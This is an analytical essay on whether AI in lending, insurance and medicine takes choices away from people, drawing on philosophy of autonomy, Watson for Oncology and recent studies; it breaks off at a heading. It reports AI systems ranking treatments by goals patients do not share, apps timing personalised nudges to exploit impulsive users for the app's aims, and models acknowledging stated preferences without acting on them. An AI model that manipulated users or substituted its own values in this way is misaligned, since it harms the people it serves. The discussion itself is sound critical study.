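# Human agency and AI in financial and healthcare decisions

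## Where AI enters money and health decisions, and what it means to decide for oneself

Lenders, insurers, hospitals and individuals now use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about money and health. A bank may run a loan application through a statistical model before anyone reads it. An insurer may use software to help decide whether to pay for an operation, and a person with a sore knee or little savings may describe the problem to a chatbot. The term AI is broad enough to cover all of these. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

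People disagree about whether AI systems used in financial and health decisions take a choice away from the person who has to live with it or help that person make it. The answer depends largely on the system's role, because who or what makes the final decision differs from one role to another.

### Four roles, and who has the last word

A gatekeeping system is an AI system that an institution uses to decide about a person. In credit scoring, a lender uses a model to estimate from an applicant's record of debts and payments how likely they are to repay, then approves or refuses the loan or sets an interest rate accordingly. In healthcare, institutions use gatekeeping systems for prior authorization, the insurer's approval that a patient needs before the insurer will pay for a treatment, and for selecting patients for extra care. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) describes "high-risk care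 management" programs that choose patients by risk score. The model used past medical spending to estimate medical need. Black patients, even insured ones, had used fewer services, so the scores understated their need, and the programs took in too few of them at every level of sickness. In all these cases, the institution makes the final decision, while the person can apply, wait and perhaps appeal.

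An advisory system recommends a course of action and leaves the decision to someone else, often a professional. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives the example of hospital software that alerts clinicians when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection; the clinician then decides whether to act. Financial professionals use decision-support systems on their customers' data in much the same way. The professional decides what to do or offer, and a competent patient or client can still refuse the offer. But relying on the system may weaken the professional's control over the decision. In a study the paper cites, financial professionals reported that the more they relied on such a system, the less they knew about their customers' data and about how to do the work without the system.

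The same kind of advice can also go straight to the person concerned, who then decides whether to follow it. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets paying users in the United States link their bank and investment accounts to the company's chatbot. The company says more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and plans. In the announcement's example, a user asks for help saving a little more. The chatbot gives general tips if no accounts are linked, but with linked accounts it proposes a $450 monthly cap on dining out, a $300 cap on shopping and an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings. It can read balances and transactions but cannot change an account, so the user would have to set up the transfer. In health, a June poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found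 that 29% of US adults use AI tools at least monthly for health information, up from 17% two years earlier.

An AI agent goes further and takes actions for a person, within limits the person has set. Robinhood, a US stockbroker, launched a version in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that customers connect an agent to a dedicated account, separate from their main holdings, and that the agent can scan analysts' notes, check how a portfolio is spread and trade shares on its own. Customers are notified of each trade, and Robinhood (2026) promises that they can disable an agent instantly. According to The Information, they had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, against a customer base of 27.7 million, and some seemed to use them mostly for research. So the customer decides how much money to put in and what strategy to follow, and the software chooses the individual trades.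 Other institutions can still restrict what agents do. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reported in October that Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts and that Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

The nearest medical example, though an imperfect one, is a pilot in Utah in which a chatbot run by the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. The chatbot asks patients about their medication and history, checks a national pharmacy database, and then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the chatbot renews prescriptions "without a doctor". However, an April 21 letter from the Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with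 Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), sets out three phases of clinician review. In Phase One, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In Phase Two, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the prescription goes out, and in Phase Three, clinicians check only a random sample.

About three months after launch, the pilot was still in Phase One, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The software was then in effect an advisory system with a physician as its user, and it would become an agent only in Phase Two. "Without a doctor" therefore describes the plan better than it describes the pilot in spring 2026. Unlike a Robinhood customer, the patient does not set the software's limits. State officials and the company agreed to exclude controlled substances, new prescriptions and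 changes to a treatment plan. The patient can still ask for a human physician.

### Autonomy, competence and authenticity

Philosophers mostly discuss deciding for oneself as autonomy, or self-government, which means deciding and acting on values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) distinguishes this from freedom. Freedom concerns whether a person can act, which requires that nothing stops them and, on some accounts, that they have the resources to do what they want. Autonomy concerns whether what they want is truly their own. A borrower who has a clear plan but can't find a willing lender is autonomous but not very free. When a slick sales pitch talks someone with plenty of money into a pointless insurance policy, that person is free to buy it, but the decision is not very autonomous.

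Autonomy in this sense requires competence and authenticity. Competence means having the mental abilities and knowledge needed to make a decision well. Buijsman and colleagues list memory, imagination, planning, self-control and emotional regulation among these abilities. Authenticity means that the values behind a decision are the person's own, and that nobody else has implanted or distorted them.

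Authenticity is the harder of the two to define. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test in which a person must want something and also want that desire to move them to act. A compulsive day trader who wants to be rid of the urge to trade fails this test. Critics reply that manipulation can shape the second desire as easily as the first, and that checking the second against a third only postpones the problem. Some philosophers therefore ask instead how a person came to hold a value. This historical approach has a practical advantage for studying AI advice, since researchers can observe whether people's values shift after they start using a system. They would still have to work out whether a shift came from reflection or from distortion.

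A person can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one area, like a smoker who runs the rest of their life well but cannot quit. Buijsman and colleagues use this point to argue that some losses of autonomy are acceptable. For example, a programmer who can no longer code without an AI assistant may have lost nothing that matters if the two write better code together. They think losing control over one's own judgments and values is much more serious.

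Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether people who freely choose to live under someone else's command are autonomous. Some say they are not, however voluntary the choice was. Others answer that this view implicitly restricts autonomy to ways of life that the philosopher approves of. Letting software manage a pension for thirty years raises a mild form of the same question. AI4People, an ethics framework that Hofmann quotes, supports the permissive view that humans should keep "the power to decide which decisions to take" and may give up a decision where something like efficacy outweighs the loss of control.

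Hofmann sorts philosophical accounts of autonomy into three standard conceptions, and the same technology can support one while undermining another. Autonomy as agency is the ability to act on one's own beliefs, values and reasons. Hospital scheduling software that maximizes throughput can reduce it without recommending anything, because it pushes clinicians to shorten counseling, which gives patients less chance to take part in the decision. Autonomy as authenticity means that a person's choices match what they care about on reflection. A system that feeds impulses and cuts the time for reflection works against this. Relational autonomy recognizes that people govern themselves with the help of families, friends, doctors and institutions, or in spite of them. Suppose a patient decides whether to have knee surgery by talking with a chatbot in the evenings for a month. She may act on good reasons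 and her own values, and still have lost something on the relational account if those conversations replaced talks with her husband and her surgeon.

### Paternalism, shared decisions and defaults

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. A soft paternalist would hold someone back from a damaged bridge only long enough to find out whether they know about the damage, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop them even if they do. An ordinary loan refusal is not paternalism on this definition, because the lender is protecting its own money. A treatment tool that doesn't account for what the patient cares about comes closer to paternalism. Algorithmic paternalism is when an AI system overrides or ignores a person's values for the sake of what it treats as that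 person's good.

The usual remedy for paternalism in medicine is shared decision-making, in which the clinician contributes medical knowledge, the patient explains what matters to them, and they choose a treatment together.

How someone presents a choice can also influence the decision. A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing, such as automatic enrollment in a pension plan. Defaults are one kind of nudge, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for any feature of a choice's presentation that predictably changes behavior without removing any option or significantly changing financial incentives.

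### Four conditions, a refused loan and a treatment choice

Meaningful agency is a person's effective ability to shape a decision about their own life. It draws on both autonomy and freedom, because neither alone captures what a loan applicant or a patient stands to lose. Its four conditions are real options, enough understanding, the person's own values as the guide, and a way to stop or reverse the outcome. Hofmann uses a related list from medical ethics: understanding, competence and voluntariness. That list mostly describes the person choosing, while options and reversibility depend more on the person's situation, which somebody else usually controls in lending and insurance.

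Suppose a nurse applies for a $9,000 loan to replace her car, and the lender refuses because its model scored her below the cut-off. Whether she has real options depends on the other lenders. She can try again if they use different information, but if they all buy the same score, they will probably refuse her too. How well she understands the refusal depends on what the lender tells her. A reason such as "short credit history" is some help, but a number alone is almost no help.

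The third condition fits this case less well. Her own values led her to want the car and accept the debt, but her reasons for needing a car play no part in the model's estimate of repayment. This does not obviously wrong her, since the money belongs to the lender. Perhaps she can ask only that her own aims shape what she applies for and what she does next.

Recourse is the technical term for a change a person can actually make that would turn a refusal into an approval. An applicant might be able to pay down a credit card, but can't go back and open a first account ten years earlier. So the nurse could receive a complete and accurate explanation, fully understand it, and still have no way to reverse the outcome.

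In the treatment case, suppose a man of seventy-eight has advanced cancer and his hospital consults a system like IBM's Watson for Oncology. Watson ranked treatments by how much they lengthen life and left out quality of life, a choice that *Ethics of AI in Medicine* criticizes as "machine paternalism". The man would give up some months to spend the rest at home with a clear head. He has several options, including no further treatment, and his doctor explains the side effects well. He can refuse a course of drugs or stop it halfway, though he could not undo an operation. He meets three of the conditions far better than the nurse does. But the ranking is based on a value he does not share, and he may never find out, because a ranked list of treatments looks like a plain medical finding. This is fairly easy to fix if the doctor knows what the system ranks by and asks the patient what matters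 to him. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that this conversation can be enough, without redesigning the software.

A Robinhood customer with a trading agent picked the service from among others, chose the strategy and can switch the agent off, though doing so doesn't undo trades it has already made. If the customer can't say why the agent bought a particular share, they may not understand much of what it is doing.

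### Where the main views part

Four views differ on how much it matters if one condition for deciding for oneself is not fully met but the others are. Those who think AI displaces choice hold that systems that rank, recommend and refuse replace a person's values with someone else's and weaken the person's ability to notice. Defenders of delegation reply that handing a decision to a capable system is itself a decision, provided the person chose to hand it over and can take it back. A third group puts results first and thinks it matters much less who decided if patients live better and savers retire richer. A fourth sees the argument about machines as a distraction from institutional power, because lenders and insurers could refuse people long before they had AI, and thinks what matters is whether anyone can hold them accountable for refusals.

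Part of this is a disagreement about values, which no study will settle. But each view also leans on claims about what actually happens to people, and there the evidence can move it:

- Does advice from AI change what people believe, value and do, or does it only inform them? If values drift without anyone noticing, delegation loses much of its defense, because the aims that steer the decision are no longer the ones the person started with.
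- When a doctor, a loan officer or an insurer's reviewer signs off on a machine's output, does that person judge the case? Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, could turn the signature into a formality.
- Can people who get a refusal find out why, contest it and win? The argument from institutional power depends heavily on the answer.
- Can a machine say what an unconscious or confused patient would want, and do it better than a surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who cannot? If it can, good results and respect for the patient's values might pull in the same direction.
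- Can someone with an AI agent follow what it does with their money, and stop it in time?
- Can designers build a value-flexible system, one whose recommendations change with the stated values of the person concerned, and will it work outside a laboratory? Success would suggest that displacement is a defect of particular products, and weaken the case against AI advice as such.

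## The case that AI takes choices away from people

People who think that AI displaces choice can argue that it does so without forcing anyone to do anything. In their best-known example, a cancer patient looks at a list of treatments, discusses it with a doctor and freely signs a consent form. They object that somebody else had already decided what the treatment should achieve, and that neither the patient nor the doctor could easily see this.

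### A ranking needs a goal

Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, built the argument of *Computer knows best?* (2019) around IBM's Watson for Oncology. Watson read a patient's age, cancer stage, test results and other details from the medical record, and the doctor checked them. It then drew on more than 300 journals, more than 200 textbooks and its training by oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It gave the doctor a ranked list of treatments in three colors: green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. Watson ranked the treatments by statistics on "disease-free survival", the time that patients live without signs of the cancer. Doctors could also look up each treatment's side effects.

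The argument runs in six steps:

1. Medical facts alone do not settle which treatment is best. Two patients with the same tumor can reasonably want different things from treatment.
2. Any ranking of treatments therefore needs a goal to rank them by.
3. Watson's goal was long survival, and it was the same for every patient.
4. The goal was in effect hidden. Nothing in the system encouraged doctors or patients to see that the order depended on a value, so they could mistake the top item for the correct answer.
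5. The patient's own goal played no part in the ranking. It could come in only afterwards, as a reaction to the list.
6. Respect for autonomy requires that the patient's goal drive the ranking from the start, so Watson threatened autonomy.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. McDougall anticipated the reply that doctor and patient can go through the list together and pick the fourth item if it suits the patient better. She thinks this gives the patient a smaller role than shared decision-making does, because the patient only comments on a ranking they didn't make. She also admits that doctors often fail to involve patients even when no software is used, and thinks a system built to follow each patient's values could improve on that.

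She treats disease-free survival as if it meant length of life, but a treatment may delay a relapse without making anyone live longer. This does not weaken her argument, because choosing between those two measures also means choosing a goal.

### Two treatments, two rankings

Suppose treatment A would give a patient five more years, with side effects that make each year worth about 0.6 of a year in good health. Treatment B would give four more years, each worth 0.9. Two systems can rank these treatments differently using the same medical facts, without an error in either. A system that ranks by survival puts A first. A system that multiplies years by quality gets 3.0 for A and 3.6 for B, and puts B first.

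Both rankings depend on value judgments. Ranking by survival amounts to the same multiplication with every year weighted at 1.0, and giving every year that weight no matter how the patient feels during it is a fairly extreme judgment.

Weighting by quality doesn't make a ranking neutral either, because somebody has to supply the 0.6 and the 0.9. If they are survey averages, a patient who can tolerate nausea has her options scored with other people's ratings. If she rated the years on treatment A at 0.75, A would win again, by 3.75 to 3.6. A comes first for anyone who thinks a year on A is worth more than four-fifths of a year on B. A patient whose goal is to see her granddaughter finish school in four and a half years may choose A whatever the totals.

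The example supports the first two steps of the argument, but it does not yet show that the patient has lost anything. If her doctor says "five years feeling rough, or four years feeling mostly well", she knows enough to overrule the list.

### Three objections from Ezio Di Nucci

Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, answered McDougall in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019). He first accuses her of confusing AI with machine learning. In his usage, AI imitates the creative things that people do, while machine learning performs calculations that people lack the time or capacity to do, and Watson only performed calculations. He worries that calling this AI makes the technology look more threatening than it is. That may be a fair complaint about newspaper headlines, but none of the six steps depends on how the software works, and a printed chart that ranked treatments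 by survival would raise the same problem.

His next objection is that McDougall underestimates personalized medicine. He argues that she judged a whole class of systems by one version of one product, and that machine learning is well placed to take account of patients' values, certainly better placed than overworked oncologists. He is right that a flaw in Watson need not be a flaw in every system. But he also accepts that Watson ought to take patients' values into account, which was McDougall's point, and she had called for software that would. Personalized medicine also usually means fitting a treatment to someone's genes, tumor or medical history. More data of that kind would improve the estimate that A gives five years and B gives four, but it would not show which one the patient prefers.

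This objection is also hard to reconcile with the end of Di Nucci's own paper. There he suggests that the real worry may be the reverse, that including the patient's point of view in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. The advice was never purely medical, since it already had survival as a goal. Opacity is a more serious concern. If the software returned only "B", a doctor could not tell whether B ranked first because of the evidence or because of a preference the patient mentioned once. Showing the years and the quality weights separately would solve most of this problem.

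His best objection is that McDougall mistakes advice for a decision. Watson supplied evidence quickly and cheaply, and then the doctor and patient decided. Human doctors have always ranked and framed options, so an objection to ranked lists also applies to them.

Di Nucci is right about who had the authority to decide, but a color-coded ranking contains value judgments as well as evidence. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024) points out that treatments trade longevity against comfort in different ways, so sorting them into "recommended" and "not recommended" already favors some trade-offs over others. *Owning Decisions* (2024) argues more generally that a system can get every fact right and still distort its user's agency by weighing the facts differently than the user would.

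Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, moved some way toward McDougall. They still hold that authority rests with the doctor and patient, at least in theory. But they observe that Watson supported the doctor's decision partly by producing its own solution, so hospitals could slide from giving it very little say to giving it full control. They also argue that IBM's choice of disease-free survival made a goal that people used to debate the new default. Finally, they imagine a doctor who defends a treatment by saying that Watson recommends it. This appeals to an authority that is not in the room, whereas a patient can at least challenge a doctor who says "I recommend it".

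McDougall's reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), rejects Di Nucci's description of her argument as "technoapocalyptic". She had said that systems like Watson bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making. This accurately describes her first paper, in which she asks for better software rather than asking hospitals to do without it.

The Ghent University philosophers Debrabander and Mertes later separated two kinds of harm that the debate had treated as one. Their paper, *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021), uses the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which concerns how well a person can reach a decision in light of their beliefs and values, and practical autonomy, which concerns whether they can then act on it. They argue that the way Watson presented its results might affect decisional autonomy, and that the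 way it produced its knowledge might affect practical autonomy.

For example, an amber label could lead a patient to believe that a treatment is medically inferior when it serves a different goal. She would then base her decision on a false belief, which a better screen would correct. But if researchers had only measured survival, or if the oncologists who trained the system never used the treatment she would have wanted, she could think clearly and still be unable to get it, and no change to the screen would help. Nobody has handed the decision to a machine in either case, so Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decisions does not resolve the problem.

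His comparison with human doctors is harder to answer. A surgeon may favor surgery for reasons the patient never hears. If the patient keeps her agency with that surgeon, she presumably keeps it with Watson too, unless the software leaves her with fewer real options, less understanding, less room for her own values or less chance to stop. Watson gave patients somewhat less understanding than a surgeon does, since a patient can ask a surgeon why. Otherwise, the harm depended on whether the doctor discussed the patient's goals or just read out the top of Watson's list. The same comparison is a good test of the later arguments.

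### From Watson to language models

Watson for Oncology, which is no longer in use, had problems besides its choice of goal. Di Nucci and colleagues cite 2018 media reports that IBM's internal documents described some of its advice as "unsafe and incorrect". In South Korean studies its advice matched that of local doctors only about 40% of the time, and the hospitals involved decided not to adopt it. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen also tried it and rejected it. In a Thai study the agreement was 83%, and the researchers attributed some of the disagreement to local oncologists' preference for non-US guidelines. This slightly supports McDougall's argument, because it suggests that the list carried one country's medical habits into another.

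Patients and doctors now put such questions to language models. Unlike with Watson, a patient can tell a chatbot what she wants, so her goal is no longer automatically left out. How much that goal affects the chatbot's answer is an empirical question.

Language models seem to have priorities of their own. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 physicians the same 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable courses of action. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient in the hospital against their will. Each model answered each case ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases. The physicians were far more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The researchers used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each gave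 to autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm and fairness. Ten of the 12 models weighted these unequally, though most fell within the physicians' range.

The comparison of consistency sets one model, asked ten times, against 25 physicians, asked once each, so it is less damning than it looks. Any one of those physicians might have been just as consistent. But if 25 patients all ask the same model instead of seeing 25 different doctors, they encounter one set of priorities rather than 25. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single widely used model would spread its particular values to large numbers of patients. Models differ from one another, so a patient could get a second opinion from another model if she knew she had a reason to.

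Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how much patients' stated values change the treatment that AI models recommend. He added statements such as "quality of life matters more than length of life" to two case descriptions and gave them to four models. Without these statements, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale of aggressiveness, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. When the patient stated a preference, every model acknowledged it every time, but the recommendations moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the possible range. (Basu's text also gives this as 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit his scale.) When the patient's statement implied which way the advice should move, DeepSeek-R1's advice moved that way every time and Gemini 3 Pro's did in 62.5% of cases.

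This was a small pilot with two cases and a single run. The models rated their own aggressiveness, and their makers have since released newer ones. A small shift can also be the right response, since a patient who worries about side effects may still need the same heart drug. But the gap between acknowledging a preference and acting on it deserves attention. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (2026) offers similar evidence. Three models scored 4.22 for comprehensiveness but only 3.27 for patient-centeredness, because they tended to inform patients without inviting them into the decision. That study scored the wording of the answers, though, and a politely worded answer could still ignore what the patient wants.

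McDougall's argument therefore still applies to chatbots, but less strongly. The goal is no longer fixed, but there is still a default, and an assurance that the advice reflects the patient's wishes could hide that default better than Watson's plain list did. But a patient who suspects this can ask the chatbot to compare the treatments again with comfort as the goal, whereas Watson offered no similar option.

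### Nudges fitted to one person

Watson's list looked the same however a patient reacted to it, but other systems learn from each person's reactions and change what they show. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, calls this a "hypernudge". Hofmann quotes her description of nudging with big data as "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent", because it tailors the choice environment to each person.

An ordinary nudge, such as a pension plan's default, is usually the same for everyone, and people can find out what it is. A hypernudge works as a loop in which the system records what someone does, predicts which wording, order or moment is most likely to get a response, shows that version, and uses the result to improve its next prediction. For example, an investing app might detect that a customer trades most late at night after a loss, and send him suggestions then. His sister, who uses the same app,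 might get hers on payday. Neither is likely to discover the pattern, even if they compare screens.

Good salespeople also read their customers and time their offers, and nobody thinks every customer of a good salesperson has lost their agency. All the options are still available. Personal tailoring can even help people do what they meant to do, for example by sending a reminder to save on the one day of the month when someone has the money. Hofmann himself says that AI could free people from framing and nudging by pointing them out.

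The late-night trader is worse off because the app's suggestions work by reaching him when he is in no state to reflect, and because they serve the app's aim of getting him to trade. His own values no longer guide the decision, and he can't correct for an influence he hasn't noticed. This is a real loss of agency, but a broker who phoned him at midnight for the same reason would cause the same loss. The app can do this to a million people every night at almost no cost, which would make an old wrong much more common if the technique works as well as the word "potent" suggests. Only experiments on AI influence can settle whether it does.

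### Errors and value shifts that users cannot see

Buijsman and colleagues focus on the person who uses the system, such as a doctor or a financial adviser. They argue that advisory systems can damage both the competence and the authenticity that make up that person's autonomy.

AI damages users' competence because most systems give no sign when they fail. With other tools, a worker can see that a shovel has cracked, and radiologists know to pause an MRI scan if the patient doesn't hold their breath. A wrong answer from an AI system looks just like a right one and may come with a high confidence score, so the user can't tell when to rely on the system and when to stop and think. Some people then trust it too little, and others accept its mistakes. Buijsman and colleagues treat this as a loss of competence even when the user's medical or financial knowledge is intact, because competence includes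 a sense of when one's own judgment is sound. Skills may also fade over time. In one study they cite, auditors who had worked mainly with support software were worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience.

Patients can rarely tell when a confident doctor is wrong, and the doctor's use of AI may not change that much. But doctors should compare an AI system with their other instruments, most of which fail in ways a trained user can recognize. The argument does show a loss of understanding here. Doctors still make the decision, but less well, and the patient bears the result.

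People who consult a chatbot themselves also bear the result, and they may have no training. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (2025) raises the further worry that patients asked for informed consent through a language model would also have to decide whether and how to use it, and might click through the process as they do with online terms and conditions. But many people also sign paper consent forms without reading them.

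Buijsman and colleagues make a more ambitious argument about authenticity. They propose that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could, at least in principle, become aware of it. Otherwise, the person cannot ask whether the change fits who they are. Some experiments suggest that people pick up a system's slant without noticing, and Buijsman and colleagues hypothesize that many such small shifts could add up over years of use. They think this would be harder to repair than a lost skill. People might regain a skill by practicing without the software, but if their values had changed, they would not easily know which values to trust.

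If AI changed people's values without their noticing, the loss would be serious, because a person could meet every other condition for agency and still be pursuing aims that came from somewhere else. But people also absorb values from parents, colleagues and doctors without noticing. If that alone made a value inauthentic, hardly anyone would have authentic values. The authenticity condition is easier to meet if it requires only that a person could notice the influence, but then many shifts caused by AI would also meet it as soon as somebody told users about the AI's slant.

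AI again stands apart because one system can push many people the same way. Buijsman and colleagues cite evidence that ChatGPT tends to reflect American norms, so its users in other countries might all drift toward those norms. The case that any one user loses agency depends on whether these shifts accumulate, and the evidence for that was thin in 2025. In the experiment on medical images that Buijsman and colleagues describe, the researchers tested people only once after taking the software away.

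### Paternalism without a father

Hofmann groups many of these worries under the term "algorithmic paternalism" and classifies them partly by what the system interferes with. Weak paternalism interferes with the means people choose for their own ends, and strong paternalism interferes with the ends themselves. A budgeting app would be weakly paternalistic if it blocked a purchase because the purchase would wreck the user's own savings plan, and strongly paternalistic if it blocked a holiday because it treated saving as better than travel.

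The philosopher Michael Kühler has argued that health apps can't interfere with either a user's goals or the means of reaching them, because they can't tell whether the user wants health for its own sake or as a means to something else. Hofmann answers that AI systems already predict people's preferences in many fields, so they could tell goals from means well enough to interfere with either. For a person whose payment an app has blocked, it probably makes little difference whether the app understood her reasons or only predicted them.

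Hofmann finds this paternalism unusual because it seems to have no "pater" (Latin for "father"), though he does not claim it is a wholly new kind. No one intends to act for the person's good, so there is no one to ask or hold to account, and it can be hard to tell whether a system serves its user or its developer. Watson's "pater" is easier to identify, because IBM chose the goal of survival. The company was far from the bedside, and patients had no practical way to argue with it.

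Watson was also probably not paternalistic in the ordinary sense, because it did not take patients' wishes into account but did not stop patients from getting what they wanted. A patient can often correct this by speaking up. Speaking up is much less likely to help when a system controls access to a treatment or when ignoring its advice is dangerous. Hofmann's own examples include AI systems that block opioid prescriptions, restricting patients in general to protect some of them.

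Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, a system that uses a patient's history of buying medication to predict whether someone who asks for opioids might be addicted. That history can include painkillers bought for a pet, and the system does not take that explanation into account. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labeled overprescribers and may risk their licenses or even prosecution. Although NarxCare formally only advises, a patient in pain could go without a drug that her own doctor thinks she needs, and a good explanation from either of them might not help. The system has much more influence than a human adviser, whom a doctor can usually ignore without risking her career. But that influence comes from the authorities that punish doctors for departing from its advice.

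## The case for handing decisions over: chosen delegation and better results

People who put their savings into a fund that picks the shares, or tell a surgeon to do whatever the surgeon thinks best, agree to let someone else decide, whereas a patient whose doctor follows NarxCare never agreed to let software judge whether she might be addicted. Defenders of delegation and people who put results first can both approve of the voluntary arrangements, so their views are easy to confuse.

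These views can lead to different judgments about the same person. Suppose a man lets his brother-in-law manage his savings because he likes to keep money matters in the family, though he knows an index fund would probably earn more. He chose freely to delegate and will probably end up poorer. Now suppose his employer pays part of his wages into a pension without asking him, and he retires richer than he would have otherwise, though he never delegated the decision. Someone who cares about chosen delegation will worry more about the employer, and someone who cares about results will worry more about the brother-in-law.

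### Delegation as a choice

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin worked out much of the theory behind chosen delegation in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. This is close to Frankfurt's test, but Dworkin applies it to how a person lives over time more than to single desires. On this view, a person can autonomously endorse an arrangement in which someone else decides. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore his later orders to untie him. An investor does much the same when she chooses to limit her own freedom by telling her broker's software to block any sale for 48 hours after a market crash.

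Dworkin also thought that manipulation or deception could undermine the reflection. So an investor who accepts the block because a misleading advertisement frightened her has not endorsed it in the way his theory requires.

The AI4People principle applies this idea to machines by holding that people should decide which decisions to give up. Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who published it in 2018, add that people should in principle be able to take back any of those decisions. Hofmann quotes their remark that in adopting AI "we willingly cede some of our decision-making power". The argument depends largely on people ceding that power willingly, and the nurse whose lender refused her car loan ceded none, because the lender chose and used the model. Chosen delegation can therefore justify many advisory systems and AI agents, but it does very little to justify gatekeeping systems.

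Ezio Di Nucci, who had earlier answered McDougall's criticism of Watson, went further in his book *The Control Paradox*. He points out that people fear losing control to new technology even though they often introduce it to gain control. For example, a person with diabetes who uses an automated insulin pump gives up control over each small dose but gains control over her blood sugar, which stays closer to the level she wants.

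The pump is such a good example because its user knows the target and can check every day whether the pump is hitting it. Someone who delegates the management of a pension may wait thirty years to learn whether it met its target. If the target is vague, or the software optimizes for a slightly different one, the person gives up control over individual decisions and may get little in return.

### When following someone else makes sense

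Choosing to delegate a decision doesn't make delegation wise. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He was thinking mainly of governments and laws, but his answer applies fairly well to a pension manager.

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions in Raz's theory. Under the best known, the normal justification thesis, an authority is justified if following its guidance leads a person to act more in line with the reasons she already has than she otherwise would. If she wants a comfortable retirement and tends to sell in a panic, a manager who keeps her invested serves her reasons better than she would. The authority must also base its directives on those reasons, so a manager who picks funds for the commission fails this condition even if the funds do well. The third, the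 independence condition, limits the theory to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself.

Raz thinks that a directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons rather than adding to it. Deferring in this way has a practical use, even if it sounds servile. An investor who follows her manager only when she agrees with him will overrule him in the crashes when she needs his judgment.

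Consent plays only a small part in Raz's theory. Kirby explains that it can decide a borderline case but cannot justify an authority that serves people badly. Raz and Dworkin disagree on this point. The man with the brother-in-law might still pass Raz's test, because keeping money matters in the family is one of his reasons.

An AI system has no right to command anyone, so Raz's theory of authority applies to it only by analogy. Raz draws this analogy himself in a passage that Kirby quotes, where he compares following an authority to taking advice or using a technical device. He says that in each case "one's ultimate self-reliance is preserved", because the person uses her own judgment to decide what to follow.

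*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models delegation to an AI system mathematically, as a bet that depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its objectives match the person's, and which problems it can reach and solve. Suppose a saver picks a suitable fund 60% of the time on her own. The software finds the best fund for its own objective 90% of the time, and its objective matches hers 90% of the time. If every mismatch counts as a failure, the software serves her well 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and she should delegate. Suppose she then asks it how much to lend a brother who is in debt. If its objective matches hers only half the time on that question, its success rate falls to 45%, and she should decide for herself. With these numbers, she should delegate only if the objectives match in more than two-thirds of cases.

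The paper's main result is that being willing to delegate every kind of problem takes almost complete trust, while delegating only particular kinds takes much less. This supports the ordinary habit of trusting an accountant with a tax return but not with decisions about one's marriage.

### Can people know what they are agreeing to?

Unlike the saver in this example, real customers hardly ever know their own success rate or the software's. Raz saw this problem and added the condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Kirby doubts that Raz held to this condition consistently, because other parts of Raz's work seem to let a government act on true beliefs about the good that its citizens reject. Kirby's point matters for AI because if a system can be justified without its users having any grounds to trust it, they are no longer selecting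 it by their own judgment, and the claim about self-reliance fails. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, attacks the condition more directly and questions whether people can know at all that an authority satisfies the theory.

A common argument for delegation is that people can have good reason to rely on a machine without understanding it. Airline passengers can't explain how a plane stays up, but they know that crashes are rare. The argument is a good one where results are recorded and made public. Investment funds publish their fees and past returns, so a saver can quickly learn something useful about them. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rare illness can't look up how similar patients fared after taking its advice, so her decision to rely on it may be voluntary without being well informed.

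Taking a decision back can also be difficult. After ten years of letting software manage her taxes and savings, a person may no longer know how to manage them herself. Defenders of delegation can answer that the same is true of anyone with a good accountant, and that she can switch providers. Switching does let her leave a provider, but it only moves the decision to another delegate. It also requires that other providers exist and that she can take her records with her.

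### People without an adviser, and people who would rather not choose

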